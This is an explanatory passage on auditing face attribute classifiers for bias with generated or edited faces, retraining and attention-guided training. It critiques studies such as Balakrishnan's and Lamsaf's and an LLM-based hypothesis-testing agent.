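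To separate the remaining overlap between attributes, they fitted the formula

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gets a face wrong, $x_j$ records whether the face has attribute $j$, and $\beta_j$ estimates that attribute's effect with the others held fixed. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

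This contradicts the same classifiers' apparent results on real photographs of members of parliament, where they made the most errors on dark-skinned women. Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the difference to hair length, which correlates with skin colour in those photographs. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, so if a test ignores hair, an effect of hair can look like an effect of skin colour.

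The conclusion about skin colour is not secure. After collecting the ratings, the researchers noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it changed a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. The earrings could have made these women easier to classify and so hidden a real bias against them. Nobody had rated the faces for earrings, so the formula couldn't correct for this. The researchers also removed faces whose gender people found ambiguous, and a small effect of skin colour may matter most for those faces.

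In *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) applied a similar procedure to three models that decide whether two pictures show the same person. Using 48,000 pairs of generated faces, they found that the models were less accurate for Black and East Asian faces.

### The answer can depend on the generator

Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, tested detectors that decide whether a picture of a face is real or computer-generated. They examined the effect of one attribute at a time while holding the labels for all the others fixed. To do this, they requested all 46,656 combinations of options for age, hair, makeup and eight other groups of features. They generated four pictures of each combination with StyleGAN and with Stable Diffusion, which are two different types of generator.

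They measured bias using the share of generated faces that a detector recognises as generated. They took the difference in this share between faces with and without an attribute, then averaged it over all combinations of the other attributes and over every decision threshold from 0 to 1. Averaging the share over thresholds gives the detector's mean score, so the measure is the average change in score when the attribute is present. This is close to the sensitivity that Denton and colleagues used.

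Baldness and the absence of makeup had statistically significant effects in eight of the ten combinations of detector and generator. But the results often differed between generators. One detector, CapsuleNet, showed significant effects for 15 of the 25 attributes on StyleGAN's faces and for none on Stable Diffusion's. An auditor who used only one of these generators would have reported either heavy bias or no detectable bias, depending on the generator.

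The explanation for the biases also changed with the generator. For the Xception detector, the correlation between the bias for each attribute and the attribute's frequency in the training data was −0.93 with Stable Diffusion and 0.03 with StyleGAN. Part of the disagreement may be unavoidable for these detectors, because they are supposed to find the traces a generator leaves. A face attribute classifier should ignore such traces, but an auditor can't assume that it does.

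Fully balanced designs also lead to requests for some implausible faces, such as bald blondes and bearded children, because the listed options pair baldness with every hair colour and don't include a clean-shaven face. People would have to check the images generated from these requests. With 23,328 matched combinations for an attribute such as gender, even tiny effects become statistically significant. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.3, an average change in score of less than 0.01 would pass Lamsaf and colleagues' strict threshold. An audit should report the size of each effect as well as its significance.

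### An agent that proposes its own tests

In all of these studies, people chose which attributes to change. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) gives this task to an agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent proposes an attribute that a classifier may rely on, generates or edits pictures to test the idea, records the classifier's scores and revises the hypothesis. To check its conclusion, it generates new pictures that should score high if the conclusion is right and others that should score low. If the scores of the two sets don't differ enough, it starts again. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

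The agent was evaluated on 130 models, each built to depend on a known attribute. Each model combines an object detector with a second program that looks for the attribute and lowers the detector's score when it is missing. One model, for example, responds fully to birds only on a beach. This design makes the correct finding certain, whereas a network may not learn a planted shortcut. However, these models are simpler than a trained face classifier, in which cues for lipstick and gender overlap.

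The agent's descriptions became more accurate over successive rounds. When the dependence was strong, another language model judged them closer to the truth than each rival method's descriptions about 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The agent also found that CLIP, a widely used image model, relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers.

Ten further models each depended on two attributes. When a model needed both, the agent identified both in four cases out of five. When either was enough, it identified both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding one. A face network that responds to either lipstick or feminine features alone would be of the second kind, so an agent that added lipstick and saw the logit rise might never test the eyebrows.

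The agent's final check could also mislead it on faces. It compares two sets of newly generated pictures, which can differ in more than the proposed attribute. If the image generator produces mostly women when prompted for lipstick and more men when prompted for bare lips, a network that relies entirely on gender would pass as a lipstick detector. Comparing the same faces edited to have lipstick or bare lips would avoid this. Li and colleagues note that the language model's assumptions can limit which hypotheses it generates, and the agent did worse when a model's dependence went against common stereotypes. A current language model would probably do better overall, but its better reasoning wouldn't remove bias from the test pictures.

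### Retraining on different faces

Editing a face tests one trained network, while changing the training data shows what networks of that type learn from a given set of faces. An auditor usually can't retrain a commercial classifier, but researchers who study CelebA can retrain their own networks.

Serianni and colleagues used retraining to explain why their maps for "eyeglasses" and "male" overlapped so much. They trained one set of models to predict "male" using only faces with eyeglasses and another using only faces without them. For the models trained on faces with eyeglasses, the "male" maps were centred on the mouth instead of the eyes. The researchers concluded that the original networks had used different features for the two attributes and that these features happened to be in the same place.

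The conclusion is plausible, but the result for faces with eyeglasses isn't enough to establish it. If everyone in the training data wears eyeglasses, eyeglasses can't help predict gender, so a network that would otherwise have used them as a cue for "male" would also have to rely on other parts of the face. The models trained without eyeglasses are more informative because they can't have learned that cue either. Serianni and colleagues report a stark difference between the two sets of maps, which suggests that the maps from the models trained without eyeglasses stayed on the eyes. If they did, the area around the eyes contains other evidence about gender. Adding eyeglasses to test faces and recording the "male" logit would show whether the original networks also used the eyeglasses themselves.

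In their second experiment, they varied the correlation between "male" and a hair attribute from −0.5 to −0.1 by changing how many training photographs came from each group, while keeping the total constant. They then checked whether a stronger correlation produced more overlap between the two maps, using Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of results. Tau is 1 if the stronger correlation always goes with more overlap and 0 if it does so half the time. For wavy hair, tau was 0.785, which means the stronger correlation went with more overlap in about 89 percent of pairs. For blond hair, tau was 0.007, or about half of pairs.

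Serianni and colleagues infer that a hidden confounder, an unlabelled feature that correlates with both blond hair and gender, keeps the maps for blond hair and "male" similar. This feature must correlate with blond hair within at least one gender, as heavier makeup would if blond women wore more of it than other women. Long hair would not qualify if blond people in CelebA tended to have it only because most of them are women. In that case, making the share of men more equal among blond and other faces would also weaken the link between blond and long hair, and the maps should overlap less.

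A simpler explanation is that the two attributes share a location, as with eyeglasses. People with blond hair often have fair eyebrows, and eyebrows also help to distinguish men from women. A network could use brow colour to predict blond hair and brow thickness to predict gender, and the maps would then overlap regardless of how the two attributes correlate in the training data. Sarridis and colleagues use the same link between hair and brow colour to explain why the brows ranked high in a gender classifier trained with blond hair as a planted cue.

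The result for wavy hair may partly reflect poor labels. The networks predicted wavy hair much less well than blond hair, scoring 0.80 for wavy hair and 0.96 for blond hair on a measure of how well they rank faces. When labels are inconsistent, the hair itself predicts them less well, and gender may improve the prediction more. The overlap would then depend heavily on how useful gender was for predicting the label in each training set.

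The experiment therefore shows that the correlation between the labels doesn't explain the overlap for blond hair, at least within the range tested, but it doesn't identify what does. To test the eyebrow explanation, an auditor could darken the brows and leave the hair unchanged. If the "blond hair" logit fell and the "male" logit hardly changed, the model would be using different evidence from the same region for the two attributes. If both changed, brow colour could be the confounder. Lengthening the hair without changing its colour would test hair length in the same way.

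### Checking a correction

Once edits have confirmed a shortcut, developers may try to remove it. Sarridis and colleagues applied a debiasing method called FLAC to their gender classifier with the planted blond-hair cue, and the maps then showed less activation on the hair and brows. This drop is evidence that the correction worked, because FLAC acts on the network's internal features and doesn't directly train the maps to change.

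The drop could still exaggerate the improvement. FaceX scales every map to the same range, so the hair can darken because another region brightens, even if the hair contributes as much to the logit as before. Sarridis and colleagues also acknowledge that the corrected model may have other biases they didn't look for. A more direct way to measure the correction would be to change the hair colour in test photographs and compare how much the logit changes before and after FLAC.

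Other methods train the map itself. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification using Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, did this for lipstick on CelebA. Their starting point was a convolutional network called AlexNet, whose Grad-CAM maps for lipstick highlighted the eyes and eyebrows as well as the mouth. A user selected the mouth on a template, and they trained the network further with

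$$\text{Loss} = w_a L_a + w_g \left( -\ln \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} \right)$$

where $L_a$ penalises wrong answers, $G$ is the set of cells where the map is above 0.5, $S$ is the selected region, and $w_a$ and $w_g$ set the importance of each part. The second part is zero when the bright cells match the selected region exactly and grows as the overlap shrinks. *Privileged Attribution Constrained Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) applies a related constraint to networks that recognise expressions.

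| Test photographs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 92.90% | 93.25% |
| Lipstick with heavy makeup | 98.06% | 98.31% |
| Lipstick without heavy makeup | 82.17% | 83.31% |
| Eyes hidden by sunglasses | 83.53% | 86.61% |

The sunglasses result is the best evidence of a real change, because the network did better when it couldn't use the eyes. The results for lipstick with and without heavy makeup are weaker evidence. Everyone in those two groups wears lipstick, so a network that answered "yes" more often would also improve. Yang and colleagues don't report the accuracy for women without lipstick, for whom the gender rule fails. Some of the overall gain may also come from the extra training, since a network trained with added pictures of mouths but no penalty on its map reached 93.14 percent.

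### When the map was the target

Yang and colleagues also present the new maps, which centre on the mouth, as evidence that the network depends less on the eyes. But the training rewarded the network for producing such maps, which it can do without changing which parts of the face it uses.

Suppose that, before the extra training, the cell over the eyes adds 3 to the lipstick logit and the cell over the mouth adds 1, so a quarter of the map is on the mouth. The earlier layers can learn to carry the evidence from the eyes into the mouth cell, whose receptive field includes them. The mouth cell then adds 4 and the eye cell adds nothing, so the whole map is on the mouth. Each photograph still gets the same logit as before, and removing the evidence around the eyes would still lower it by 3, so the training that was meant to improve the map has made it less accurate.

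Attention-guided training may not always fail in this way, and the sunglasses result suggests that this network did change. But a high score on the trained map no longer shows whether a network uses the lips or has moved other evidence into the mouth cells. Switching to a similar method, such as HiResCAM, doesn't help much, because on an ordinary ResNet it would repeat the trained pattern.

The auditor should instead measure things that training didn't reward. For lipstick, these are how much the logit changes when lipstick is added or removed, how much it changes when only the eyes and brows differ, and how accurate the network is for women without lipstick. An occlusion map is more informative than Grad-CAM here, because covering the eyes affects the evidence from them even if the network has moved it elsewhere.

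Edited faces can also stop being an independent test if the network was trained on similar edits. In *Fair Attribute Classification Through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2021) use a GAN to balance training data, for example by adding or removing glasses so that glasses and hats are no longer correlated. A network trained on such pictures may learn how that GAN draws glasses and do well on the GAN's edits without improving on real faces. An audit of that network should use a different editing program and include real photographs of the combinations that were rare in the original data.
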